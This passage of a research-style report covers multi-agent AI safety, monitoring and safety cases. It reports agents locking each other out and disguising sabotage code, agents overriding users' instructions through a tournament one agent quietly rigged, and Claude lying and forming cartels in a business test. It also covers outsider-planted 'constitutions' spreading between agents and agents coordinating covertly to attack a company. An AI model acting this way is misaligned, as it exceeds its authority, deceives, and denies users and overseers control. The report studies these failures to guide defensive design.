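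Price-fixing falls under competition law, but the same kind of collusion could affect safety if an operator relied on one agent to check another.

### Three migrations on one server

Anthropic's main test of incompatible instructions used three agents, all copies of the same model. Each ran on its own virtual machine, and a fourth machine held a backend, the server-side part of an online service. The backend was written in the programming language Python. Anthropic told one agent to rewrite it in Rust, another in Go and the third in TypeScript. None of them had any information about the others at first. Anthropic ran 120 four-hour episodes for each model it tested.

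The instructions conflicted directly because only one version could take over as the backend. The agents soon noticed that something was undoing their work. With every model, the agents treated the changes as deliberate interference and began to sabotage one another. They locked each other out of accounts, ran programs that kept shutting down their rivals' work, and disguised harmful code as harmless or as another agent's work.

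Some of the recorded reasoning shows how an agent can arrive at a drastic step. One copy of Mythos Preview noted that it could remove the other agents' access and that doing so might harm real colleagues. It weighed this against an endless struggle that would leave the server unusable. The argument is not absurd, but the agent was considering removing the others' access before it had established who they were working for.

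Anthropic sorted the episodes by how they ended.

| Outcome | Meaning | What Anthropic reports |
|---|---|---|
| Force | One agent locks the others out | Together with unsettled episodes, the majority for Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 |
| Passivity | All but one agent refuse to continue | Occurred in some episodes |
| Truce | All the agents agree on a way to end the conflict | 98 percent of episodes for Mythos 5 |
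| No settlement | The conflict is still going on after four hours | Dozens of episodes for Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 |

The newer models, Opus 4.8 and the two Mythos models, mostly reached a truce within two hours. In many of these truces, the agents recognised that the others had received different instructions and were not hostile. They removed their harmful code, left written apologies, explained the conflict and asked for a person to step in. A human supervisor can act on the explanations, though the apologies are not evidence of regret.

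The 98 percent figure, about 118 of 120 episodes, describes only how the episodes ended. In some Mythos episodes, one agent had already won by force, then reversed the lockout and agreed to a truce. Anthropic says that Mythos models often lock out the others before settling, and concludes that models better at carrying out tasks are not necessarily better coordinated and may resort to force sooner. For a safety-critical system, the share of episodes in which any agent used force at any point would be more useful, because a ten-minute lockout that does little damage to a programming project could be fatal if the locked-out agent was controlling the air supply.

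### Truces that dropped a user's instruction

In several episodes, copies of Mythos 5 agreed to hold a tournament, in which they tested how well the application performed in each language and kept the winner. The agent assigned to Rust proposed objective criteria, while noting in its reasoning that Rust would probably win under them and that it should avoid appearing to have chosen them for that reason. The other two agents accepted the result and gave up the migrations their users had asked for.

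The choice of measure can decide such a contest. Suppose the Rust version answers a request in 2 milliseconds and the TypeScript version in 8, but the company's staff already know TypeScript and would need twelve weeks to learn Rust. Rust is faster, but if 8 milliseconds is fast enough, TypeScript is better on everything the staff care about. The agents had no authority to decide which measure mattered more.

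A count of completed tasks would not reveal the problem. The comparison below assumes that an agent left in control finishes its migration.

| How the episode ends | Instructions carried out | Who decided |
|---|---|---|
| The agents keep overwriting one another | None | Nobody |
| One agent locks out the others | One | That agent |
| The agents hold a tournament | One | The agents together |
| The agents stop and ask | None so far | The users |

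By that count, the tournament is no better than the lockout, and stopping to ask looks as bad as fighting for four hours. Of the four, though, only stopping to ask leaves the choice to the people entitled to make it. Anthropic counts both the tournaments and the requests for help as truces, so a high truce rate does not show how often the users' wishes were respected.

The figures are also of little use for estimating how often such conflicts happen in practice. Anthropic says that behaviour in real use inspired the experiment, but the company created the contradiction on purpose. *The Agents Called a Truce. Why Did the Users Still Lose?* (2026), a commentary on a technology blog, points out that the agents also had full administrative rights, and that such rights and contradictory instructions seldom occur together in normal use. It adds that Anthropic tested only its own models and released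 neither a formal paper nor the code. The experiment is good evidence that these models can escalate a conflict in this way, but other developers' models, or agents with fewer rights, might behave differently.

### Harm without hostility

Agents can also ruin a shared resource without trying to obstruct anyone. In another of Anthropic's experiments, agents had to get jobs through a system with limited bandwidth and had no other way to coordinate. They set up background programs that requested access 30 times a second. In one run they made 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted 117 jobs.

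Each agent had a reason to send requests so often. Suppose a system accepts ten requests a second and divides those ten among the agents in proportion to how many each one sends.

| Requests per second | Accepted for agent A | Accepted for each of the other nine | Rejected in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ten agents send 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Agent A sends 30, the others send 1 | 7.7 | 0.26 | 29 |
| All ten agents send 30 | 1 | 1 | 290 |

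Agent A gains a lot by sending requests more often if the others do not. Once they all do, each has the same share as at the start, and the system has to reject 290 requests a second. If rejecting a request also uses capacity, fewer jobs get through than before. No agent has attacked another, and each request is harmless by itself.

Limiting how often each agent may ask would prevent this, as would an agreement among the agents. Anthropic suggests a shared forum where the agents could agree on such rules, but notes that its success would depend on the agents' instructions and the model's tendency to cooperate.

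Copies of one model are especially prone to this kind of failure because they tend to make the same choice at the same time. When 30 agents started work on a game together, 18 of them each created a separate line of development with the same name. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, where each player does better by betraying the other but both do better by cooperating, the agents settled on one strategy and all betrayed one another simultaneously. Anthropic expects more variety in real use, where agents have different histories and come from different developers, but it still expects agents that face the same situation to act more alike than people would.

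### Two weeks of agents on shared channels

In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) studied agents in a less controlled setting. Twenty AI researchers spent two weeks trying to make six agents misbehave. Some agents were based on Claude Opus 4.6 and others on Kimi K2.5. Each had a virtual machine, a memory, an email account and access to shared chat channels, as well as an owner who had set it up and controlled its permissions. The researchers were testing whether weaknesses exist, so the study does not give failure rates.

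A researcher who owned neither of two agents told them to reply to each other's messages and end each reply with a question. The exchange lasted at least nine days, during which the agents designed a protocol for coordinating with each other and one scheduled a task to check for new messages indefinitely. They used about 60,000 tokens, the word fragments that language models process, far fewer than the 27 million that one of Anthropic's larger groups of agents used in a single experiment. Neither agent had a condition for stopping, which is worrying because the same instruction given to agents that controlled equipment could keep the equipment running for as long.

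In an earlier attempt to create a loop, an agent read its own messages in a shared channel and mistook them for messages from a second copy of itself. It began posting its source code so the two could compare. Another agent worked out what was happening but did not intervene, and the confusion ended after about six minutes. Much like the Mars lander, the agent had a wrong model of the process, but its error could arise only because several agents shared a channel.

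Instructions also spread from one agent to another. A researcher persuaded an agent to adopt a "constitution", a set of rules in an online document that he could edit afterwards. He then added special days on which the agent was to behave in particular ways. The agent followed the new rules and tried to talk other agents into shutting down. It also shared the document with another agent without being asked. This gave the researcher, who had no authority over either agent, a way to influence both, and none of the owners' commands would have revealed it.

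The same openness could be useful. When a researcher asked two agents to move some files, one refused and the other complied. The agents later read each other's reports in a shared channel, and the one that had refused warned the other that the request looked like an attempt to probe the system. The agent that had complied then said it would stop complying with such requests and asked their owner for guidance.

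But agreement between agents can be weaker evidence than it seems. The same two agents received an email claiming that someone had taken over their owner's chat account. Both correctly rejected it as a trick, but they confirmed this by asking the chat account that the email said had been stolen. Each then treated the other's agreement as support. Because they relied on the same faulty check, both could have missed a real takeover.

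Shapira and colleagues trace many of the failures to the agents' lack of a reliable way to tell whom they serve. A language model receives its owner's instructions, a stranger's email and the contents of a document as the same kind of text. The agents often complied with whoever had spoken most recently or most insistently. Arbitration by priority can resolve conflicting commands only if the system can tell where each command comes from.

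In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity test coordinated through a hidden message board and then attacked the AI company Hugging Face. Anderson argues in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (2026) that tests of single agents cannot predict this group behaviour.

### Negotiation between models or authority outside them

Some evidence suggests that better models will learn to settle conflicts themselves. In the migration experiment, the newer models settled more often and sooner. Anthropic also gave groups of four agents a decision in which the facts they all shared pointed to the wrong option and facts held by individual agents pointed to the right one. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85 percent of the time, compared with 17 to 36 percent for groups of other models. Pooling private knowledge is part of negotiation, so this is an improvement. But a single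 agent with all the facts was right nearly every time, which suggests that the groups lost some of what they knew in discussion.

Other results suggest that some of the improvement comes from agents avoiding one another. When groups of up to 80 agents built a computer game, those based on Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 proposed hundreds of changes, which often clashed, and few ended up in the finished program. Agents based on Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview got most of their changes accepted, but largely because each agent kept to its own files. Only the Sonnet 5 agents both shared work and had a high acceptance rate. Working separately is sensible for software that can be divided into files, but controllers that share a cabin's air or a grid's voltage cannot do this.

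Training may also create opposite risks. Anderson reports that OpenAI believes its agents deferred to one another partly because it had trained them to work as subordinates. An agent that readily adopts a group's goal is easier to coordinate but also easier to draw into collusion. An agent trained to resist others keeps to its own task and may fight other agents over it. When Anthropic trained Claude to withstand hostile agents and to run a business, Claude began to lie, threaten rivals and form cartels in a test of competing businesses. Anderson says the behaviour disappeared when Anthropic omitted this training for Opus 4.8.

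The opposing view is that authority has to be settled outside the models. *The Agents Called a Truce. Why Did the Users Still Lose?* argues that stronger models will get better at exchanging messages and acting together, but that this does not ensure that the joint action is still what the users wanted. It proposes rules that the agents cannot rewrite:

- limits on the resources an agent can use
- conditions under which work stops and a person decides
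- access only to what the task requires
- a check of the result by someone other than the agents that produced it

In some of the game experiments, Anthropic named one agent chief executive and told the others to take assignments from it, but this made little difference to the result. The commentary attributes this to the agent having no power to cancel work or control budgets. That is plausible, though Anthropic did not test a chief executive with those powers.

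The case for outside authority is stronger when the instructions themselves conflict. However skilled they were, the three migration agents could not have worked out which user had the final say, because nobody had decided. The best they could do was notice the contradiction, stop and ask. The operator could have prevented the conflict by choosing one language before the work began.

Rules set in advance cover only the conflicts someone foresaw, so the agents' own judgement still matters for the rest. A better test would repeat the migration experiment with limited access rights and a named person who can decide, and count how often agents used force at any point and how often they dropped an instruction without asking. If newer models did well on both counts without the outside limits, the case for leaving more to negotiation would be much stronger.

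### From servers to physical equipment

The experiments by Anthropic and by Shapira and colleagues took place in software. The driving test by Hammond and colleagues comes closest to physical control, but the models only chose actions in simulated scenes. Hammond and colleagues expect groups of agents to spread to energy management, transport networks and other critical infrastructure. Results from software experiments cannot provide an accident rate for such uses.

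They show how an agent with broad access can treat another controller as an obstacle, and this behavior doesn't depend on the task being programming. The consequences would differ in a safety-critical system, because the Mythos agents could restore an account they had locked but could not have undone an injury.

Physical processes also limit how long agents can negotiate. If each step in the crew module lasted one minute, the heater and the cooler would reach their limits after 100 minutes, so two agents that took two hours to agree on a common temperature would finish after the cooler had lost its reserve. Agents would have had no time to negotiate in the last seconds of the Iberian blackout.

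A Simplex design, in which a simple backup controller can take over both machines, could keep the module safe while the agents negotiated. But the agents in the migration experiment used their administrative rights to shut down programs that blocked them. If the backup controller ran on a computer where they had the same rights, they could shut it down too.

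## Detecting harm early in a system with several controllers

A warning about a conflict is useful only if enough time remains to respond. Detecting the hazard, deciding what to do and carrying it out must together take less time than the hazard needs to cause harm:

t<sub>detect</sub> + t<sub>decide</sub> + t<sub>act</sub> < t<sub>harm</sub>

Suppose each step in the crew module lasts one minute, so the heater and the cooler reach their limits at minute 100. The crew can stop the drift by swapping the two targets. If they need 45 minutes to find the cause and make the change, an alarm has to reach them by minute 55. After the swap, both outputs fall by 0.1 a minute, the same rate at which they rose, so a cooler that has reached 5 takes another 50 minutes to return to zero and regain its full reserve.

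Gathering information also takes time. *Approaching Current Challenges in Developing a Software Stack for Fully Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a driverless car whose watchdog program had to collect status reports from several software modules before it could react. When the module that locates the car failed, a programming error delayed the reaction. Without the error, the car could have braked within about 20 milliseconds of the failure. At 20 m/s, it would travel 0.4 m in that time, compared with 20 m in one second.

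*Agent Status Protocol (ASP)* (2026) points out that a crashed language-model agent looks just like a slow one, which makes silence hard to interpret. If agents report every 10 seconds and a monitor waits for three missed reports, half a minute passes before anyone can respond.

### Measurements that change before harm occurs

A leading indicator is a measurement that changes before harm occurs. The comparison below shows what a monitor could record in the crew module at step 50. The first entry is harm itself, which is not a leading indicator.

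| What to measure | Crew module at step 50 | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Harm itself | None | It comes too late to prevent the first injury |
| Safety margin | The cooler has 5 of its 10 units left | Someone has to know which limit matters |
| Total effort against net effect | The outputs add up to 10, but their net effect is 0 | Some designs use opposing actions on purpose |
| Repeated reversals | None, because both outputs rise steadily | A steady conflict produces no reversals |
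| Broken assumptions | More heat has not warmed the cabin | Someone has to have recorded the assumption |
| Overrides by people | None, unless the crew have noticed something | They depend on people's attention |

A temperature alarm would never trigger during the drift, because the cabin stays at 20.5 °C. But the combined output rises by 0.2 a step, so an alarm with a threshold of 2 on that output would trigger at about step 10, some 90 steps before the limits are reached.

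Combined output can also be high for good reasons. Suppose the targets are in the right order, with the heater at 20 °C and the cooler at 21 °C, and equipment adds 4 °C of heat. The cooler alone then has to run at 3.5, which would trigger the alarm although nothing is working against it. A better measure subtracts the net effect from the total effort:

(h + c) − |h − c| = 2 × min(h, c)

This value is zero whenever only one machine runs, and in the drifting module it exceeds 2 at the same step as before. The threshold still has to suit the design, because some systems, such as an air conditioner that is drying the air, are designed to work against themselves.

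A safety margin can be a robustness value, like those used to judge the drone's flight, which measures how far a system is from breaking a requirement. Tracking a margin detects harm early only if engineers choose the right one. In the crew module, that is the cooler's reserve, not the cabin temperature.

When controllers take turns, reversals are the clearest sign of conflict, as when the energy-saving and mobility applications lowered and raised the same cell's power. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (2026) describes a hypothetical system of 45 agents in which technical and account-management agents pass the same issues back and forth. Each transfer looks reasonable to the agent that makes it. A central record would show that this happens with 18 percent of issues, although designers expected only 2 percent to need three agents.

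A monitor can also check whether an action had its expected effect. When the heater controller raises its output by 0.1 at the first step, the cabin does not warm by the expected 0.1 °C, and this is the earliest available signal. On real equipment, sensor noise would hide a single difference that small. The proposal to recheck the assumptions behind each network command applies the same idea to forecasts and shared resources.

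A rise in overrides suggests that people disagree with what the controllers are doing, but a fall can mean either that the conflict has ended or that the human supervisor has stopped paying attention.

### The cumulative-sum test

When readings vary, a small but lasting change is easy to miss. Suppose two network applications normally reverse each other's settings about 4 times an hour, and an alarm triggers at 10. If an update raises the average to 7, most hours will stay below 10.

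The cumulative-sum test, which the statistician E. S. Page published in 1954, adds up the excess from one reading to the next:

S<sub>t</sub> = max(0, S<sub>t−1</sub> + x<sub>t</sub> − μ − k)

Here x<sub>t</sub> is the new reading, μ is the normal average and k is an allowance for ordinary variation. The sum starts at zero and triggers the alarm when it exceeds a threshold H. Engineers often set k to half the increase they want to detect, so to detect a rise from 4 to 6 they would use k = 1. With H = 8, the test might run as follows.

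| Hour | Reversals | Reversals − 5 | Running sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 3 | −2 | 0 |
| 3 | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 8 | 3 | 4 |
| 5 | 7 | 2 | 6 |
| 6 | 8 | 3 | 9 |

The alarm triggers at hour 6, although no single hour had more than 8 reversals. The sum cannot fall below zero, so a quiet night does not offset a rise the next morning.

A higher threshold gives fewer false alarms but delays detection. If the average rises to 7, the sum grows by about 2 an hour and reaches a threshold of 8 in about 4 hours, or 16 in about 8 hours. That delay uses up part of the time budget. The test also needs a sound value for μ. An engineer who first measured the crew module after step 100 would find a constant combined output of 20 and could easily mistake it for normal.

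### One monitor for several controllers

Some failures show up only when a monitor reads several controllers together. *EvoEye* (Cheng, Briand and Xie, 2026) presents such a monitor for Apollo, Baidu's driving system. The monitor reads messages from four modules, which detect objects, predict their movements, plan a path, and control the steering and braking. A neural network combines the latest five sets of messages, which cover about a quarter of a second, and estimates the risk of a collision in the next 3 seconds. Cheng and colleagues chose that horizon because earlier researchers considered the period from 0.5 to 3 seconds before impact useful for preventive action.

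The simulator tests covered an intersection and a highway where other cars cut in. The intersection tests compared the method with time to collision (a rule based on distance and closing speed) and with an anomaly detector that flags unusual messages.

| Monitor | Collisions preceded by a warning | Median warning time |
|---|---|---|
| Joint monitor | 98 of 99 | 2.8 s |
| Time to collision | 99 of 99 | 1.1 s |
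| Anomaly detector | 82 of 99 | 3.7 s |

The joint monitor warned of all 25 highway collisions, a median of 4.2 seconds ahead. Each estimate took about 2.5 milliseconds, so computation used almost none of the available time.

The anomaly detector received the same messages from the same modules but was trained only on drives without a collision. Its poorer coverage suggests that a monitor needs examples of what goes wrong as well as combined data from the modules. Developers can create such examples by simulating crashes, but they cannot simulate a conflict that nobody has thought of.

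The highway warning times should also be read with caution. The monitor learned to recognise the last 3 seconds before a collision, yet its median warning came 4.2 seconds before impact. Some of these warnings may have recognised a collision early, while others may have been chance alarms on drives that happened to end in a crash. Cheng and colleagues found that another rule was credited with detecting 3 highway collisions although all its alarms fell outside the 3-second window.

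To fill gaps in the monitor's training, a program searched for simulated situations in which the monitor's predictions were most wrong, then retrained the monitor on them. Given the same six hours, this method improved detection of previously missed dangers more than random simulations or a search for crashes did.

Language-model agents need to be monitored together, and by more than their conversations. *CASPIAN* (2026) tracks how an attack spreads among agents through messages, memory, tools and the programs they run. When the researchers removed the record of program execution, the other records could not fully replace it. The study tested attacks, but ordinary conflicts may leave similar traces. In the server migration, for example, a program that repeatedly shut down a rival's work would appear in the execution record even if its owner never mentioned it.

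Checking every step of every agent can be expensive, particularly if another language model does the checking. Looking closely only when something seems suspicious saves money, but *AgentSoV* (2026) warns that this can miss a failure that is hard to notice where it starts and spreads to later agents. Its method instead chooses in advance which stages to monitor, using techniques that engineers developed for placing sensors. When the agents belong to different companies, there may be no company that has all the records. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) argues that an organisation can have complete information about its own agents and still miss a harmful pattern across the whole group.

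### False alarms when conflicts are rare

Suppose a monitor detects 99 percent of real conflicts between controllers and wrongly flags 1 percent of harmless situations. It makes 10,000 checks a day, and only one coincides with a real conflict. The monitor will almost certainly detect that conflict, but it will also raise 9,999 × 0.01 ≈ 100 false alarms, so only about one alarm in a hundred is real.

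| Harmless checks wrongly flagged | False alarms a day | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | 1% |
| 0.1% | 10 | 9% |
| 0.01% | 1 | 50% |

Better sensitivity would hardly help, since even a monitor that detected every conflict would still raise the same 100 false alarms.

The thresholds used for the joint driving monitor's warning times were chosen to flag 5 percent of safe moments, but a drive contains hundreds of moments, and one flagged moment is enough for an alarm. The published precision and detection rates imply that the monitor raised an alarm on 42 of the 50 highway drives that ended safely. A third of the highway test drives ended in a collision, far more than on any real road, so real use would produce many more false alarms for each collision.

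A stricter false-alarm target of 1 percent reduced the number of safe highway drives with an alarm from 42 to 30, but the monitor then detected only 21 of the 25 collisions. Engineers can also try to reduce false alarms by requiring several flagged moments in a row. If errors were independent and each moment had a 5 percent chance of a false alarm, three in a row would occur once in 8,000 cases. In the highway test, however, requiring three in a row reduced the number of drives with a false alarm only from 42 to 39. Successive moments were 0.05 seconds apart, so a scene that caused one false alarm was likely to cause another.

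Combining different measurements works better if their errors have different causes. If two independent signals each flag 1 percent of harmless checks, requiring both before raising an alarm would produce about one false alarm a day instead of 100, and would still detect 98 percent of conflicts. The overlap between heater and cooler output might form such a pair with the cabin's failure to warm, but not if one faulty power supply disturbed both readings.

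### Why rare harm is a poor signal

After *n* hours without an accident, an operator who judges safety by counting accidents can say with 95 percent confidence only that the accident rate is below about 3/*n* an hour. This bound assumes that accidents happen at random at a rate of λ an hour. The probability of none in *n* hours is then e<sup>−λn</sup>, which falls to about 5 percent when λn = 3.

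After a thousand hours without an accident, the accident rate could therefore still be as high as one every 333 hours. To show that accidents happen less than once in a million hours, the operator would need 3 million hours without one, which would take a single crew module 342 years. A fleet of 1,000 modules could collect those hours in 125 days. But as in mobile networks, each update to a controller during that time makes the earlier hours less relevant.

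Near misses happen more often than accidents, so they provide information sooner. Suppose a fleet has 300 near misses and 3 accidents a year. Chance typically changes the yearly count of near misses by about 17, or 6 percent, and the count of accidents by 1.7, or 58 percent. If a new arbitration rule halves both, the drop from 300 near misses to 150 is too large to be chance, but a drop from 3 accidents to 1 or 2 could be.

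This reasoning assumes that near misses and accidents have the same causes, and that the ratio of accidents to near misses stays roughly constant. If the new rule prevents only mild near misses, it could halve the count without preventing any accidents.

In *Misbehavior Forecasting for Focused Autonomous Driving Systems Testing*, Naziri, Stocco and two colleagues (2025) examined how easily near misses turn into collisions. From simulated drives that had ended safely, they picked moments when another road user came close to the car's predicted path. They then reran about 10 seconds around each moment with a small change, such as a different model of nearby vehicle or a different steering angle. In 1,811 altered runs with two driving systems, they found an average of 122 collisions, compared with 53 when they altered moments chosen at random.

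Near misses did point towards danger, but they left out much of it. For one of the systems, the researchers also altered every second of every drive and found 233 collisions, although overlapping clips may have counted some situations more than once. The selected near misses accounted for only 94 of these.

The researchers then looked at the time to collision, distance and relative speed in the original, safe drives. Failures rarely followed from one extreme value. In one type of traffic situation, they occurred although the time to collision had been above 30 seconds, and in another although the vehicles had been more than 150 metres apart with modest relative speeds. A monitor with a separate threshold for each measure could therefore have raised no alarm. Combinations of values were not reliable warnings either, since a program trained to recognise them was right in only 12 to 41 percent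 of the cases it flagged.

Naziri and Stocco found an interaction between two modules in Apollo. When a nearby car moved into Apollo's lane, the planning module chose a sharper path around it. The control module then swung the car from side to side, and the swings could grow until the car left the lane and hit a wall or a pole. Of the 30 failures with Apollo, 21 were collisions with objects. A monitor that measured only the distance to other cars would not have detected this danger, but a count of steering reversals would have risen before the crash.

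Failures can also occur in situations far from any near miss. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) reports that some driving systems failed in test cases that were not among the most critical, so testing only the most critical ones would have overlooked these failures. Near misses are more useful for finding problems than for proving that none remain.

### Finding the responsible pair

Once a monitor has detected harm, engineers need to find out which controllers caused it. The part that behaves abnormally may only be passing on another part's error. *Hierarchical Fault Localization for Autonomous Driving Systems* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a car that stayed behind a nearly stationary vehicle instead of overtaking. The prediction module had wrongly forecast that the other vehicle would block the way, which made the planning module appear to be at fault. The paper's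 method tests possible explanations against recordings of all the modules, and it identified the responsible module in eight of nine real bugs. Across all the tests, most of the method's mistakes were confusions between neighbouring modules.

Methods that look for one faulty part are poorly suited to conflicts between controllers. *MoDitector* (2025) attributes a crash to a module only if exactly one module failed beforehand, which leaves many crashes unexplained. *Who Broke the System?* (2026) finds the earliest step whose correction would have turned failure into success, and holds the agent that acted at that step responsible. In a conflict, correcting either controller's command may be enough to prevent the failure, in which case this rule assigns all the responsibility to the controller that acted first.

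A better test reruns the events with each controller switched off. For the crew module, the final combined outputs would be as follows.

| Controllers running | Combined output |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0 |
| Heater only | 0.5 |
| Cooler only | 0.5 |
| Both | 20 |

The pair's joint effect is 20 − 0.5 − 0.5 + 0 = 19, so almost none of the output comes from either controller's own task. Twenty controllers form 190 pairs, but 20 reruns, each leaving out one controller, can be enough to find a harmful pair. If one pair causes the harm, the harm stops only in the two reruns that leave out a member of that pair. If two separate pairs can each cause the harm, switching off one controller will not stop it, and engineers have to test combinations.

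*Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) shows how such a test can mislead when a failure needs two mistakes. If the other mistake stays in place, each mistake appears fully responsible, and the two shares add up to about 200 percent. If the other mistake may disappear in the rerun, each can seem irrelevant. Shah uses the Shapley value, a game theory method that averages each step's contribution over every combination of the other steps. In an artificial case, it assigned 0.44 and 0.45 to two equally responsible steps and about 0 to an irrelevant one, for a sum close to the correct total of 0.91.

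Language-model agents may act differently each time, so a rerun can succeed by luck. *ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) corrects for this with a placebo. It restores the situation before a chosen step, replaces the agent's action and lets the agent continue five times. It then does the same with the original action and subtracts that success rate from the first. If 60 percent of runs succeed with the replacement and 20 percent with the original action, the estimated effect of the change is 40 percentage points.

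Many methods skip the rerun and have a language model read the record. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026) notes that some of these methods define a cause by what would happen after a correction but never make the correction. Shah cites a benchmark on which the best language-model method identified the decisive step only about 14 percent of the time.

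Replay requires a system that engineers can restore to an earlier state. Canale and Soulis used a simulated online shop, and Shah excludes real tools whose actions have lasting effects. Engineers can't restore a real cabin this way, so they have to simulate it. If the simulation omits the link through which two controllers affect each other, neither will appear to have caused the harm.

Switching off a real controller as a test can be dangerous. If the crew turned off the cooler after step 100, the heater would still be at 10 and the cabin would jump to 30.5 °C. The heater controller would need 11 steps to bring the cabin below 22 °C. A gentler test holds one output constant. If the crew fixed the cooler at 5 at step 50, the heater would rise from 5 to 5.5 and stay there, and the cabin would warm by half a degree to 21 °C. The crew could identify the pair responsible because the drift would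 end.

### What human supervisors can do in time

On the control panels of older plants, each alarm needed its own light and wiring, which limited their number. Software made alarms almost free, and installers began to add them out of habit. In the last 11 minutes before the July 1994 explosion at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, two control-room workers faced 275 alarms, or one every 2.4 seconds. Systems with several controllers are prone to such floods of alarms because one conflict can push many measurements past their limits at once. Grouping alarms that share a likely cause helps more than making each one louder.

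People also learn to ignore unreliable alarms. Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995), in *Human Probability Matching Behaviour in Response to Alarms of Varying Reliability*, gave volunteers a demanding task and interrupted it with alarms that were real 25, 50 or 75 percent of the time. About nine in ten volunteers responded roughly as often as the alarms were real. The experiment did not test a rate as low as the 1 percent of the first monitor in the calculation above, but the results suggest that people would ignore nearly all of that monitor's alarms, including the real one.

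Automation can also weaken people's understanding of the process. In *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation* (1995), Endsley and Kiris had people navigate with the help of an automatic adviser, which then failed. Those with less awareness of the situation took longer to decide what to do. People who had kept more control over the decisions lost less awareness, so involving people in the task is better than asking them to watch a screen.

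Even an attentive person needs time to take over. *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (Eriksson and Stanton, 2017) reports a simulator study in which 26 drivers took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to resume control at 70 mph in normal motorway traffic. The drivers faced no immediate danger, so they had no reason to rush, but at that speed a car covers about 800 metres in 25.7 seconds. The joint driving monitor's median warnings of 2.8 and 4.2 seconds would be too short for many of these drivers. A driver warned by the monitor would also have to work out which controllers were in conflict, which the drivers in the experiment did not have to do.

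An operator can therefore rely on human supervisors for slow conflicts, such as the drift in the crew module, if the alarms are few and most are real. When there are only a few seconds to act, the first response has to be automatic.

### Automatic intervention and its risks

Suppose a car travelling at 10 m/s receives a warning when it is 28 m, or 2.8 seconds, from a stationary obstacle. Its brakes take 0.5 seconds to respond and then slow it by 5 m/s². If the monitor brakes at once, the car stops after 15 m. If a driver needs 1.9 seconds to take over, the fastest time in the experiment, the car would need 34 m to stop and would hit the obstacle at 7.7 m/s.

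The case against automatic intervention rests on false alarms and on the harm that a wrong response can do. Let *p* be the probability that an alarm is real, B the harm that intervening prevents when it is, and C the harm that intervening does when it is not. Intervention reduces the expected harm if

pB > (1 − p)C

When only one alarm in a hundred is real, intervening on every alarm is justified only if the harm prevented by the one real intervention is at least 99 times the harm done by a needless one. A five-second trading pause does so little harm that it may meet this condition even with many false alarms, but emergency braking on a busy motorway may not.

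Even stopping can do harm, as in reported cases of robotaxis blocking ambulances. In *When Stopping Fails*, Tandon, Tapia Lopez and colleagues (2026) review public reports of such incidents and add that driverless cars cannot interpret the authority or instructions of people directing traffic.

After intervening, a system also needs a workable alternative. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) tested simulated cars that received faulty high-level commands. Conventional vehicle safety checks did not detect these faults, because a car can drive safely and still be unable to complete its task. Rejecting a bad command helped only when the monitor acted early and the car had an effective fallback.

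Language models can also act as supervisors, but a model that is good at explaining failures may not be good at preventing them. Canale and Soulis had five models watch simulated office agents. Once per run, each model could replace an action that could not be undone, such as a refund. They deducted 5 points for every intervention and included runs that would have succeeded anyway. GPT-6.1 Sol was among the best at diagnosing failures afterwards but was the weakest live supervisor. A small model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, was one of the two best live supervisors. The agents made honest mistakes and had no conflicts with one another, so the ranking may not hold when agents conflict. The gap between diagnosis and prevention is still a reason to test a supervisor live before relying on it.

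The more often a supervisor checks a run, the more likely it is to intervene needlessly. Runs in this experiment had an average of 17 points at which the supervisor could step in. If it wrongly intervened at 1 percent of these points, independently each time, it would disrupt about 16 percent of the runs that were going well.

Designers can reduce the risk by matching the response to the strength of the evidence. In the crew module, swapping the two targets does little harm even if the alarm is false, so a monitor could make the swap automatically at step 10 and tell the crew afterwards. Shutting down the cooler should require much stronger evidence and a check of the heater's output.

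## What organisations that run such systems must do

The crew module's cabin can be unsafe when its heater and cooler both run, even if each supplier has provided an honest test report. Each report is based on the assumption that no other machine will act on the cabin temperature, which is false when the module contains both.

The suppliers can't easily close this gap, because the heater's supplier may not know that the cooler exists and can't change the cooler's software. The operator puts the two machines in the same cabin, so it has to show that they are safe together or pay someone else to do so.

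Ciaran Martin, a former head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues that rules for AI agents should start from the principle that each agent has an owner who is responsible for it. He compares the owner to the parent of a badly behaved small child, and expects the principle to be hard to apply. It is a sensible start, but even when every controller has a responsible owner, no one may be responsible for the controllers' combined effect.

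### A safety case for the combination

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given setting. Its author starts with a broad claim and divides it into smaller ones until tests, calculations or records can support each one. Britain made safety cases compulsory for offshore oil platforms after Piper Alpha exploded in 1988, killing 167 people. The Safety Critical Systems Club (2022), a professional network, notes in *Safety Assurance Objectives for Autonomous Systems* that many regulators require a safety case or the more general "assurance case".

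For the crew module, the broad claim could be that the cabin stays between 18 and 24 °C while both machines run, even after a sudden heat load. The suppliers' reports would be part of the evidence, but the operator would have to add at least the following.

| Element | In the crew module | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Named owner of the combination | One engineer who can refuse a product or change either target | Contracts that give the engineer this power |
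| Order of authority | A backup controller overrides both machines, and the crew can override the backup | Tests with conflicting commands and with a broken connection |
| Reassessment after every change | New software, targets or equipment reopen the case | A test of the whole set for each combination of versions |
| Shared logs | Both outputs, both targets and the temperature on one clock | Engineers can reconstruct a past drift from the log alone |
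| Tested safe state | Both machines off, with a limit on how long the crew can stay that way | Trials that start from normal and from saturated outputs |

The owner must have the power to end a conflict, not just to advise the two suppliers about it. The order of authority must cover lost contact as well as contradictory commands, so the safety case should state what the cooler does when it loses contact with the backup controller.

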